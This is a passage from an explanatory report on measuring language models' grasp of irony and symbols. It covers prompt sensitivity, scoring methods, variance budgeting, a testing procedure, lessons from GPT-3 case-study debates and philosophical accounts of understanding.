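Sclar and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Falcon models (both 2023) with ten layouts on each of 53 tasks. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest, for Llama 2 13B, was 76. Other researchers often quote the 76-point spread, but it is now dated and isn't the largest in the paper. With 320 layouts, Llama 2 70B reached a spread of 88 points on one task. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

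The spread between the best and worst scores is hard to interpret without the number of prompts, because adding prompts can widen it but never narrow it. Going from 10 to 20 prompt layouts widened it by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. Some of the spread can also be chance. If a model's true accuracy is 70% with each of ten prompts, and the tester tries each prompt on a different random set of 100 items, the best and worst scores will differ by about 14 points on average. Using the same items for every prompt removes much of this noise.

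### Which summary answers which question

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions instead of changing the layout. They collected about 5,000 instructions for 39 tasks and tested 20 models, the newest from 2023. They propose three ways to summarise a model's scores: the best score, the average, and a combination of the two.

combined = best × [1 − (best − average)]

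In an invented example, two models take the same irony test with the same four prompts (all figures are percentages):

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 66 | 70 | 74 | 78 | 72 | 73.3 |
| Model B | 71 | 72 | 72 | 73 | 72 | 72.3 |

A and B have the same average score, but a tester who used only prompt 1 would report that B is five points better, and one who used only prompt 4 would report the reverse.

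A company that will build one fixed instruction into its product should compare the best scores, where A does better. If thousands of users will phrase the question in their own ways, the average is more relevant, and it gives no reason to prefer either model. If bad results would be especially damaging, the company should compare the worst scores, where B does better. A researcher who wants to claim that a model can recognise irony should report the average with the lowest and highest scores, since a claim about general ability shouldn't depend on one lucky wording.

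The combined score is meant to reward models that are both good and stable, but here the unstable one scores higher. When the average is 72%, the combined score rises with the best score until the best score reaches 86%. Reporting the average and the range separately seems clearer.

The choice of summary matters for real models too. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct 7B and Vicuna 13B (both 2023) tied for the highest score with their best prompts, 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15% across all prompts.

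In "snarks", one of the 39 tasks, the model has to pick the sarcastic one of two similar statements. Mizrahi and colleagues measured how similar the rankings of 11 models were under different instructions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity was 0.82 on snarks, compared with 0.27 to 0.54 on simple word puzzles such as naming a word without a certain letter. They also found no statistically significant difference between the instructions on snarks. This is mildly reassuring, but a stable ranking doesn't mean the scores themselves were stable, and each instruction was tested on only 100 items.

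Luck also inflates the best score when several prompts are about equally good. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives the expected inflation as the standard deviation of the noise times the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, where K is the number of prompts. For ten prompts that average maximum is about 1.54, so if the noise has a standard deviation of three points, the best score will be about 4.6 points too high on average.

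Mizrahi and colleagues advise using one set of items to choose the prompt and another to report its score. In an irony test, all versions of a story should go into the same set. Otherwise, the tester may choose a prompt that happens to suit a plot in the final test. *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (2025) states that several prompts were tried and the most effective ones reported. Readers should treat such scores as best cases.

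### How much of the variation comes from scoring

Testers commonly score a model's output in one of three ways. In rigid matching, a program looks for an exact word or pattern in the written answer. In probability scoring, the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to the allowed answers, as Hu and colleagues did with the numbers 1 to 4. In the third method, another model judges whether the written answer means the same as the answer key.

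Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that the first two methods create much of the prompt sensitivity that researchers attribute to models. They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered the questions in up to six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. Gemini 2.0 Flash then graded the answers, given each question and its correct answer.

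The most striking result is for Gemma 2 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates with probability scoring, and the standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points with the model grader.

The ranking of the models also became more stable. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from different templates (1 means identical rankings). Each row compares the same models.

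| | Type of question | Matching or probabilities | Model as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Multiple choice | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | Multiple choice | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple choice | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Free answers about stories | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | Free answers | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The sixth benchmark, SimpleQA, has no standard matching program. With the model grader, its correlation was 0.81.

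MATH is the exception. Its matching program recognises when two differently written formulas are equal, and it gave results as stable as the model grader's. The problem with the other benchmarks therefore seems to be bad matching, not the lack of a language model as grader. Results for two older models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B (both 2023), also became much steadier with the model grader, so the improvement isn't just because newer models are more robust.

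Probability scoring can go wrong when a model is unlikely to start its reply with one of the allowed labels. One of the templates asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that obeys will start with "I", so the probability that it starts with "B" shows very little about which option it would choose. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, found a similar problem with prompts that contain no instruction. Every allowed label can then have a tiny probability, which makes the comparison between them close to random. On multiple-choice questions, clear instructions reduced the variation across ten prompts from 20–30 points to 2–3 points for small models from 2023 to 2025.

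Messing gives an example from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Four prompts gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth didn't ask for a letter, so the models wrote longer answers, many of which hit the length limit before they were complete. If Messing had counted the incomplete answers as wrong, the share of the error variance due to prompts would have risen from 2.7% to 70%.

Hua and colleagues go too far, though, when they conclude that templates have minimal impact on whether answers are correct. They had people grade the answers to 300 questions under all twelve templates, and only 73% of the questions got consistently right or consistently wrong answers. For the other 27%, whether the answer was correct changed with the template, but the gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

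In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in 13 models, the newest from 2025. Rewording the questions typically changed average accuracy by 0 to 5 points, but up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong. They suggest also measuring the share of questions a model gets right with *at least one* wording and the share it gets right with *every* wording.

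Rewording the prompt can lower larger models' scores too. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compared each model's normal score with its worst score among several rewordings, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 points and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7 (both models are from 2025). Typos and spacing errors lowered their scores more, by 6.5 points for Claude and 9.3 for GPT-5.

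### Does better scoring help with irony?

None of the six benchmarks in *Flaw or Artifact?* tests irony, sarcasm or symbols. How far the result applies to these tasks probably depends on the answer format.

When a model only has to answer "yes" or "no", a grading program has little to misread apart from refusals and occasional muddled replies. Most of the prompt sensitivity in yes/no tests of irony probably comes from the model clearly changing its answer between prompts, which a better grader can't fix. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer on many tweets once its prompt included a solved example.

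A program that matches words can't reliably score free answers. If the key states that Amy thinks the show was a disaster and a model writes "She's laughing at the pair of them", the program will miss the agreement. A model grader can do better, but it has to understand the irony to see that the two agree. If it misreads irony in the same way as the model it is grading, it can mark a wrong answer correct. Seeing the key makes grading easier, though not trivial. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, the grader agreed almost perfectly with people on most benchmarks, but its chance-corrected agreement fell to 0.67 on the free answers about stories, which are the closest to irony. People also agreed least with one another on those answers.

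The grader also has a prompt, so its verdicts can change with the wording. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five model graders, including GPT-4o (2024) and Kimi-K2.5 (2026), five versions of the same grading instructions. Agreement between the versions was 0.47 to 0.69 for judgments such as whether an answer was correct, and 0.26 to 0.39 for more subjective ones, such as whether a reply was interesting. When the instructions were identical, agreement between repeated runs was 0.89. Yes/no grades matched more often than grades on a scale, but were less consistent after correction for chance. Checking an explanation of irony against a key probably falls between the objective and subjective tasks.

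### When a rewording changes the task

All of these methods assume that the prompts ask for the same thing. As Kishore (2026) points out in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a rewording that changes what the test measures is a different instrument, not a different prompt. This can happen even with factual questions. In an example from Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" was reworded to ask about a "geographical location". Llama 3.1 (2024) answered "Sudan's confluence", which is a reasonable reply to the new question but doesn't match the key, "Khartoum".

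Researchers use checks to catch such cases. Romanou and colleagues accept a change if the correct answer stays the same and no necessary information disappears. Faghih and colleagues use one model to judge whether two questions ask for the same information and another to check that each question implies the other. People agreed with the models on 92% to 98% of the pairs.

These checks are less reliable for implied meaning, because two questions can be interchangeable on some stories and not on others. Three questions about Amy's remark show the problem:

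| | Sincere remark | Ironic remark | Lie to the director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Amy being ironic? | No | Yes | No |
| Was she saying the opposite of what she thought? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Was she only pretending to be pleased? | No | Yes | Yes |

On a test with only sincere and ironic remarks, all three questions have the same answer key, so they would pass the check that Romanou and colleagues use. Adding one lie shows that the first question differs from the other two. A tester should therefore check the wordings on the most awkward items, not just on typical ones.

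Rewording the stories is even riskier. "Tonight we gave a superb performance" and "The show went well tonight" have much the same literal meaning, but the exaggeration in the first is a cue to irony. For symbols, replacing "sandals that look like a butterfly" with "colourful sandals" could remove the symbolic meaning. It's safer to reword only the instruction.

### Items, prompts and repeated runs

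A score can be off because the items happened to be easy, because the prompt happened to suit the model, or because the model gives different answers when it runs twice on the same input. Kishore and Messing both separate these sources with generalizability theory, a method from educational testing. In a simplified version for one model, the variance of the average score is

σ²(item)/N + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(item × prompt)/(NV) + σ²(run)/(NVR)

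N is the number of items, V the number of prompts, and R the number of runs for each combination of item and prompt. The second term doesn't contain N, so adding items won't reduce the error from using a single prompt. The third term accounts for prompts that help on some items and hurt on others.

Suppose that the four variances are 0.15, 0.0016, 0.04 and 0.02, which would be plausible for a model that gets about 70% right. A tester who can afford 1,000 answers could spend them in several ways:

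| Items | Prompts | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 5.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 4.3 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 4.1 points |
| 250 | 4 | 1 | 3.3 points |

Testing a mix of items and prompts is the best use of the budget here, and repeating the same prompt is the worst. The right mix depends on how much scores vary across items and across prompts, which the tester has to estimate from a small pilot. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, items accounted for about 80% of the error variance and prompts for very little. When models graded the safety of replies from four 2025 models, the choice of grader mattered most and the prompt wording hardly at all.

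Agreement between runs can give false confidence. In Kishore's simulated example, repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed at 0.93, but the estimated reliability across other acceptable prompts and models was only 0.74.

The items also have to be independent. Guo and colleagues' 140 stories are versions of ten plots, so for generalising to new plots, the sample size is closer to 10 than to 140. *New Report* (NIST, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider set is harder to estimate, but it's usually what people care about.

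When two models take the same test, the tester should compare their scores item by item. A hard story lowers both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the story's effect. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the formulas for these paired comparisons.

Wording affects people too, so a human baseline from one instruction also shows the result for only one possible wording. Subasic and colleagues gave ten annotators the same reworded instructions as their model graders. The annotators' agreement was 0.80, which was much higher than the models' but not perfect. A fair comparison gives people and models the same wordings, background information and answer scale.

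### A procedure for an irony or symbol test

The following procedure should be manageable for a small team:

1. **Fix the items and the key.** Include context pairs and awkward cases, such as lies for irony or an unusual use of a familiar symbol. Don't reword the stories or descriptions later.
2. **Write six to ten instructions**, the number that Kishore recommends. Vary the phrasing and layout, but keep the definition of irony or symbol and the available answers the same. Treat demonstrations and requests for reasoning as separate experiments.
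3. **Check that the instructions are equivalent.** Have at least two people answer the awkward items with each one, and drop any instruction that changes what the correct answer should be.
4. **Set aside some plots or symbols for development.** Use them to fix the scoring program and, if the test needs a single best prompt, to choose it. Leave them out of the final results.
5. **Run every model with every instruction on all the remaining items.** Start a new chat each time, and repeat a sample of the runs. Record the exact model version, the date and the settings.
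6. **Check the scoring by hand.** Read every answer that the program couldn't classify and a sample of those it could. For free answers, use at least two model graders, and have people grade a sample without knowing which model or prompt produced it. Report refusals and unreadable answers separately.
7. **Calculate the results for each instruction.** For irony, give the hit rate, false-alarm rate, d′, c and pair accuracy. For symbols, give pair accuracy, and keep conventional and situated symbols apart.
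8. **Summarise across instructions.** Give the average, the lowest and the highest score, and the share of pairs that the model gets right with every instruction.
9. **Estimate the uncertainty.** Draw plots and instructions at random, with replacement, recalculate the average, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives a rough interval. Use the same draws for every model.
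10. **Test people in the same way.** Divide them among the instructions and give them the same information and answer choices as the models.
11. **Publish all the prompts and raw answers**, including those from prompts that did badly.

A report might read, with invented numbers: "Across eight instructions, the model's pair accuracy averaged 71% (lowest 66%, highest 76%; 95% interval 62% to 79%). It got 55% of pairs right under every one of the eight. Its sensitivity (d′) stayed near 2.1, while its bias (c) ranged from −0.6 to −0.1. People averaged 78% with the same instructions." A reader could tell that the wording mostly changed the model's bias.

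## What a case study of a few prompts can and cannot show

Most people form an opinion about a language model by typing in some prompts and reading the answers. In a case study, someone does this more carefully, publishing a handful of prompts and answers and arguing about what they mean. People may decide that a model understands symbols after seeing a few good readings of poems, or that it doesn't understand irony after seeing it take one joke literally.

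The best-documented arguments about what a few prompts can show concern GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Most of the prompts tested common sense rather than irony or symbols, and GPT-3 is now far out of date. But people on both sides published their prompts, repeated each other's tests and occasionally admitted mistakes, so readers can check what the examples established.

### The lawyer in the bathing suit

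Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, list the results of 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). Most tests gave GPT-3 the beginning of a short story, and the two judged whether its continuation was reasonable. OpenAI hadn't given them access, so an acquaintance who had it, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests. He ran most prompts twice, once at "temperature" 0, where GPT-3 always picks the continuation it calculates to be most probable, and once with settings that allow some randomness.

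In one prompt, a defence lawyer dressing for court finds that the suit trousers are badly stained. The lawyer's bathing suit is clean and very stylish French couture. GPT-3 completed the prompt twice, once at temperature 0, and both times the lawyer decided to wear the bathing suit to court. Marcus and Davis marked both answers as failures because no real lawyer would consider doing this. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (MIT Technology Review, 2020), they concluded from tests like this that GPT-3 had "a poor grasp of reality".

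Critics replied that the prompt strongly suggests this ending, since there would be little reason to mention the French couture and Isabel if the bathing suit were going to stay in the drawer. Gwern Branwen, a writer who had experimented with GPT-3 since June 2020, advises people to follow Grice's maxims when they write prompts, because readers assume that the details in a text are relevant. GPT-3's task was to continue the text, which looks like the start of a comic story.

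That seems right about the prompt, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 had learned what lawyers wear. A model could put the bathing suit in court because it was continuing a joke or because it had never learned that lawyers don't wear one there. The bailiff's failure to notice may not settle the matter, since it could be part of the joke. A tester could separate the two explanations by asking directly whether a lawyer may wear a bathing suit in court, or by putting the same facts in a letter to an advice column.

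Gwern argues more generally that sampling a model's answers can prove that it knows something but not that it doesn't. He compares this to an IQ test, which is hard to ace by accident but easy to fail on purpose. A model may fail because the prompt is unclear or has too few examples, or because the settings are unsuitable, so what matters is "whether any prompt works". Reynolds and McDonell's view that demonstrations mostly locate a task the model has already learned is consistent with this.

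*Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* took questions that Marcus had used against the older GPT-2 and put them to GPT-3, with a prompt telling it that it was talking to Stephen Hawking, who answers correctly "even though sometimes your questions are silly". GPT-3 answered all of them well, with about one retry because it froze. But GPT-3 was also a much bigger model than GPT-2, so the prompt can't account for all of the improvement.

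Gwern's argument that a success proves knowledge holds only if the success is hard to get by luck, and anyone can get a single yes/no question right by guessing.

### "Yo be real"

In 2020, people also noticed that GPT-3 answered nonsense questions as if they made sense. When asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, it answered two. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI found that it stopped doing this if the prompt described an AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and then gave two examples. Arram Sabeti tested a longer version of this prompt in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. GPT-3 correctly identified 14 of 15 nonsense questions and 29 of 36 sensible ones. Five of the seven sensible questions it rejected were ones it couldn't have been expected to answer, such as what Larry Page's Gmail password is.

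The argument started again in June 2022, when Douglas Hofstadter and David Bender wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3's answers to absurd questions revealed a "mind-boggling hollowness". The LessWrong user rictic responded in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* (2022) with a short "yo be real" prompt. Rictic tested text-davinci-002, a 2022 version of GPT-3, flipped a coin before each question to decide whether it would be nonsense, and published the complete output of a single attempt. In that attempt, the model distinguished the nonsense questions from the sensible ones.

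This was more careful than most demonstrations, but Davis (2022) suspected that the model was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, so he asked questions that were meaningful but odd. He also allowed a third answer, "I don't know", because "yo be real" is a natural reply to a sensible question that nobody could be expected to answer. The prompt included one solved example of each kind, and he reported every question he asked with it.

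| GPT-3's answer | Questions (of 25) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Yo be real" | 4 | Are there any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand? |
| "I don't know" | 14 | Does anyone in the city of Minneapolis play the clarinet? |
| An actual answer | 7 (5 right, 2 wrong) | Are there more residents of Seoul or lakes in Minnesota? |

Three of the four questions that got "yo be real" were meaningful, as Davis had predicted. The fourth asked for the name of the prophet Amos's pet lobster. Davis also ran some of the questions with rictic's exact prompt, and those that got "yo be real" in the main test got it there too, so his extra option didn't cause the mistakes.

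One of the five right answers deserves little credit. GPT-3 correctly said that people in Buffalo would see a solar eclipse on April 8, 2024, but it said the same about April 7. Its pair accuracy on the eclipse was therefore zero.

Davis concluded that GPT-3 separated the three categories better than chance but was "certainly not reliable", and he noted that the sample was very small. His test contained hardly any nonsense, so it measures false alarms and shows almost nothing about how often GPT-3 recognises nonsense. The test is consistent with rictic's result but shows that the result depended on which sensible questions rictic asked.

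A different objection, from a commenter on rictic's post, is that the prompt makes the task much easier by announcing that some questions will be nonsense. The commenter guessed that a model might normally expect one question in 10,000 to be nonsense, but about one in three after the announcement. To become 80% sure that a question is nonsense (odds of 4 to 1), a model starting from one in three (odds of 1 to 2) needs evidence that is 8 times as likely to appear in a nonsense question as in a sensible one. Starting from one in 10,000, it needs evidence about 40,000 times as likely. A crude cue, such as "prime number" and "Obama" in the same sentence, might be enough in the first case but not in the second. Asking "Is this remark ironic?" helps a model in the same way, by suggesting that the remark may be ironic.

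### The dead woman who goes to work

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, tested GPT-3 more systematically in *More GPT-3 and symbol grounding* by changing one prompt a little at a time. He gave text-davinci-001, another GPT-3 version, a list of lines that all began "She died on Friday the 5th." The first five continued with her going to work at the office, one line for each day from Monday the 1st to Friday. The last line broke off after "On Saturday the 6th". The model gave a probability of over 99.7% to the dead woman going to work. When Armstrong asked it directly whether people who die can go to work at the office, it replied that there is no evidence that they do.

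He then deleted every mention of her death except the first.

| What happens on Saturday | Share of continuations |
|---|---|
| She went to work at the office | 43% |
| She was found dead | 34% |
| She died | 11% |
| She stayed at home or did not go to work | 11% |

So the model's continuations reflected her death more when the text mentioned it less often. Armstrong attributes this to three competing patterns: repeating the previous line, reacting to the death, and treating Saturday as a day off. Repeating the sentence about her death strengthened the first pattern. Moving that sentence to the last line made continuations about death more likely, and adding "It's the weekend!" made staying at home more likely. He concludes that GPT-3 had some understanding of what the words meant, "but not a lot".

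Someone who had tried only the first prompt would have reported that GPT-3 doesn't know what death is. Even the second prompt leaves some doubt, because "found dead" may just be common in texts that contain "died". A commenter suggested controlling for this by changing the first sentence to "She died on Sunday the 7th". The woman is then still alive on Saturday, so a model that follows the story should rarely write that she was found dead. Another commenter thought the first prompt looked like a poem or a joke, and wouldn't have been surprised if the woman had turned up at the office.

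### Three claims that need different evidence

People on both sides of these arguments often moved between three claims without noticing.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can do this under some prompt | One prompt, and enough correct answers on new items to rule out luck |
| The model usually does this | A random sample of the items and prompts that the claim covers, with every result counted |
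| The model does this for the right reason | Items on which the real ability and the suspected shortcut give different answers |

The bathing suit story is weak evidence against the first claim because it is a single, misleading prompt. Rictic's post supports the first claim, at least for fairly ordinary questions, but not the second. Davis's odd questions count against the second claim if it is meant to cover all meaningful questions, but they don't settle how GPT-3 would do on the more ordinary questions people typically ask.

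Sabeti's test provides the best evidence on the third claim. When Sabeti asked GPT-3 how a computer hard drive works, it at first answered "yo be real". He noticed that both questions beginning with "How" in his demonstrations were nonsense. After he added two sensible "How" questions, the model answered correctly.

He then wrote eight sensible questions that resembled the nonsense examples in his prompt, and GPT-3 rejected six of them as nonsense. One of the examples was about where rocks learn to play piano, and GPT-3 also rejected "Where do people learn to play piano?" The score of 29 out of 36 leaves out these eight questions, so it overstates how well the model could spot nonsense.

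A model can also succeed for the right reason under one prompt and still fail most of the time. Direct questions about a fact don't show whether a model will use it. Examples are Armstrong's dead woman and the models that identified Amy's deception of the director but still labeled her ironic.

### Can anyone refute a claim of ability?

If one successful prompt is enough to show that a model has an ability, no experiment could show that the model lacks it, because a defender can always respond to a failure by suggesting another prompt.

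The solution is to state in advance which prompts count. For example, someone might claim that, with an instruction of under 100 words and no solved examples, a particular model can tell irony from lies in at least 80% of new stories. They get 20 attempts to find a good instruction using practice stories, then test the best one on a large set of stories that nobody has used before. If the model gets only half of them right, the claim is false as stated. They can still say that 200 attempts would have been enough, but that is a weaker claim.

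The new stories help show whether a prompt succeeded by luck. A model that guesses has a 1 in 32 chance of answering five yes/no questions correctly. If it guesses independently with each of 20 prompts, the chance that it gets all five right with at least one of them is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or about 47%. The chance that it then guesses the answers to ten new questions correctly with that prompt is less than one in a thousand.

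The prompt also mustn't supply the understanding it is meant to test. If it states that lawyers can't wear swimwear in court, a sensible continuation shows only that the model can follow an instruction. Giving the same prompt to a much weaker model is a useful check, because if every model succeeds, the prompt probably contains most of the answer.

Failures can be informative even without a fixed limit. Gwern tested whether GPT-3 could learn parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. However many examples he added, the model gave the two answers almost exactly equal probabilities. This lack of partial progress is much better evidence than one silly continuation, though it doesn't prove that no prompt would work. Gwern asks critics to try several strategies, check the settings and look at where the answers go wrong. Marcus and Davis did some of this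 when, for example, they reran a prompt about a birthday present because they thought its original ending might have been unfairly difficult.

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet one of his readers that within three years an AI would be able to draw at least three of five complicated scenes correctly. Because the terms were fixed in advance, nobody could change the standard later, but the bet covered only five prompts. Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, reports that ChatGPT 4o met that standard in June 2025. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepts that Alexander has a strong case for having won, but denies that the result shows a general ability to build scenes from their parts.

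### What five successes are worth

Suppose that a model answers correctly in five out of five random trials. How often would it be right in the long run? If its true success rate is p, it gets n independent trials right in a row with probability pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the rate at which a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

For five trials, p is 0.05^(1/5), or about 0.55. Any lower rate would produce five successes in a row less than 5% of the time.

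| Successes in a row | Lower bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

Five perfect answers are therefore compatible with a model that fails almost half the time. By the same calculation, five failures in five trials put the upper bound on the success rate at about 45%, so they don't show that the model never succeeds.

Even these bounds don't apply to hand-picked examples, because the formula assumes that someone drew the trials at random and counted all of them. If a model succeeds 30% of the time and someone tries 20 prompts, there is a 76% chance of at least five successes. They can then publish only five successes, and readers will see a perfect record. A critic can likewise publish only failures.

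Readers need to know how many answers the author discarded. Gwern, who is unusually open about this, reports that he had to read 50 to 100 GPT-2 poems to find one worth showing, but only three to five from GPT-3 once he had a good prompt. That ratio measures the improvement better than the poems he chose to show.

The trials also have to be independent, and trials in one conversation often aren't. A commenter on rictic's post pointed out that each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next question. After one invented answer, the model may be more likely to invent another, so ten answers in one chat may be much weaker evidence than ten answers in separate chats.

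### How striking examples mislead

Marcus and Davis judged 71 of their 157 results to be successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed. They rightly call these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be difficult and tried them out on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, without recording the prompts that got reasonable answers there. The list also includes near-duplicates. The list shows that certain failures happened, but not how common they were.

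An article has room for only a few examples, which usually makes the selection effect stronger. In one failure described in the *MIT Technology Review* article, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggests sawing the door in half. In another, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette, and GPT-3 goes on to discuss the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. The full list shows that GPT-3 answered both prompts acceptably under the other setting. Marcus and Davis deserve credit for publishing the list, because nobody could have checked this without it.

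Retests can be selective too. In *My Bet* (2022), Alexander retested a newer version of GPT-3 on six of the article's prompts that GPT-3 had failed in 2020. He gave it 4.5 points out of 6. But suppose a model passes each prompt half the time, at random. If it is retested on six prompts it failed, it will pass three on average, and at least four about a third of the time, without having improved.

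Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, therefore reran the whole set, without most of the duplicates, on text-davinci-002. It succeeded on 40 of 80 prompts (50%), compared with 45% in 2020. They agree that the new version gave far fewer bizarre answers, but the five-point difference could easily be due to chance. Some answers had also got worse, which Alexander couldn't have noticed because he tested only prompts that GPT-3 had previously failed. For example, GPT-3 correctly answered in 2020 that if two of six frogs leave a log and three join, there are seven, but in 2022 it answered five.

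Both sides can cite the same answer as evidence. The newer GPT-3 still had the lawyer wear the bathing suit to court, but added that this would normally be inappropriate and suggested apologising. Alexander gave it half a point for identifying this as a bad idea. Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails* (2022), lists it among the examples that have "stood the test of time".

Random sampling makes single answers unreliable. The economist Gary Smith asked GPT-3 four times in early 2022 whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with eyes closed. The answers included yes, no, and "That depends. Do you have a TV?" In March he got the same sensible answer twice, and some of his other questions got better answers from one day to the next. He concluded that OpenAI's contractors were correcting GPT-3's answers by hand.

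*Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a blog post, repeated this accusation, then withdrew it after OpenAI denied the practice and Smith said he had been mistaken. GPT-3's answer to one question, whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, had seemed to improve overnight. But when a reader asked the question a few times, the answers included both using a match and using either one, so the day-to-day changes may have been due only to chance.

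The larger change between January and March may have come from a new version of the model. "GPT-3" was the name of several models, and outsiders often didn't know which one they were using or how OpenAI had trained it. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* says that its author, like many others, was wrong about how text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 were trained. A case study that names only "GPT-3" or "ChatGPT" can be impossible to repeat a few months later.

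Publishing an example can also spoil it as a test. Marcus points out that OpenAI kept its training data secret, so nobody could rule out that it contained his and Davis's prompts. When Alexander reran some of Marcus's older GPT-2 prompts, he added a similar new example each time to check for this, and he found no sign that OpenAI had inserted fixes by hand. This precaution matters more as examples become famous, because a model that now answers the prompt about the lawyer and the bathing suit correctly may have been trained on this debate.

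### What case studies do well

Marcus writes that he and Davis could develop only "a pretty good hunch" from so few tests, and that what matters is whether the general kind of failure recurs, not whether a specific prompt still fails. A case study is a sensible way to look for kinds of failure, because one clear failure shows that a problem exists, and a larger test can then measure how common it is.

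In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis asked GPT-3 in 2022 when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again, and told it to think step by step. GPT-3 answered that Sally must bury the cow, which takes a few hours, and that a new cow must then be born, which takes nine months. It concluded that the cow would be alive again in nine months at the earliest. A score would show only that this answer is wrong, but reading it shows that GPT-3 substituted a new cow for the dead one.

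When Davis then asked about "that exact same cow", GPT-3 still said about nine months, but when he asked whether the cow would *ever* be alive again, it said no. The word "when" implies that the cow will come back, and GPT-3 seems to have accepted this. Davis describes the published answers as somewhat cherry-picked for failure, so they can't show how often GPT-3 made this mistake. A proper experiment would use many pairs of "when" and "will" questions about things that can't happen. The same method would work for irony. A tester could ask "Why was Amy being ironic?" about a sincere remark and see whether the model objects.

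Close reading is most useful when an answer is long. Davis also asked how much milk a dead cow would produce next week if she had reliably given 7 gallons a day. GPT-3 replied that, logically, a dead cow produces no milk, but that, mathematically, the answer is 49 gallons. A scoring program that looks for a number could mark this right or wrong, depending on where it looks. Interpretations of poems and pictures also mix good and bad claims. Padó and Thomas noticed from reading such answers that their models found a symbol in nearly every artwork.

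## What correct answers show about understanding

Suppose a model gets full marks on a careful irony test. It answers correctly for every context pair under every instruction, and it identifies Amy as being ironic with Cathy and lying to the director. People could still disagree about whether the model understands irony, because they mean different things by "understand".

### Four views of understanding

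Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2026 framework that distinguishes ability-based accounts of understanding from model-based ones. On an ability-based account, a model understands irony if it keeps answering correctly when the plot, the speaker or the wording changes. People usually judge one another this way, as when a teacher checks whether a pupil understands long division by setting new sums, without looking inside the pupil's head. The account has a problem if a model passes every variation anyone has thought of but turns out to rely on a cue that none of them removed. For example, a model that treats every clash between words and events as irony would mistake a lie for irony, but tests without lies would not reveal this.

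On a model-based account, understanding also requires that the right answers come from the right internal process. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss "Blockhead", an imaginary machine from a 1981 article by the philosopher Ned Block that looks up every reply in an enormous table. It seems to understand nothing, however good its replies are. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a system that handles new stories well can't be using a complete table. But it could be using a collection of rough rules, which would take up far less room and could still get many stories right for bad reasons.

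Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, also think that tests should examine the process behind an answer. They imagine an engineer who programs a robot to touch its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot passes the mirror test, which psychologists use to check whether animals and children recognise themselves, but it doesn't recognise itself. This view would be hard to defend if people who understand irony equally well used different processes, because a model would then have no single right process to match. The evidence that Katsos and Kissine review suggests that they do.

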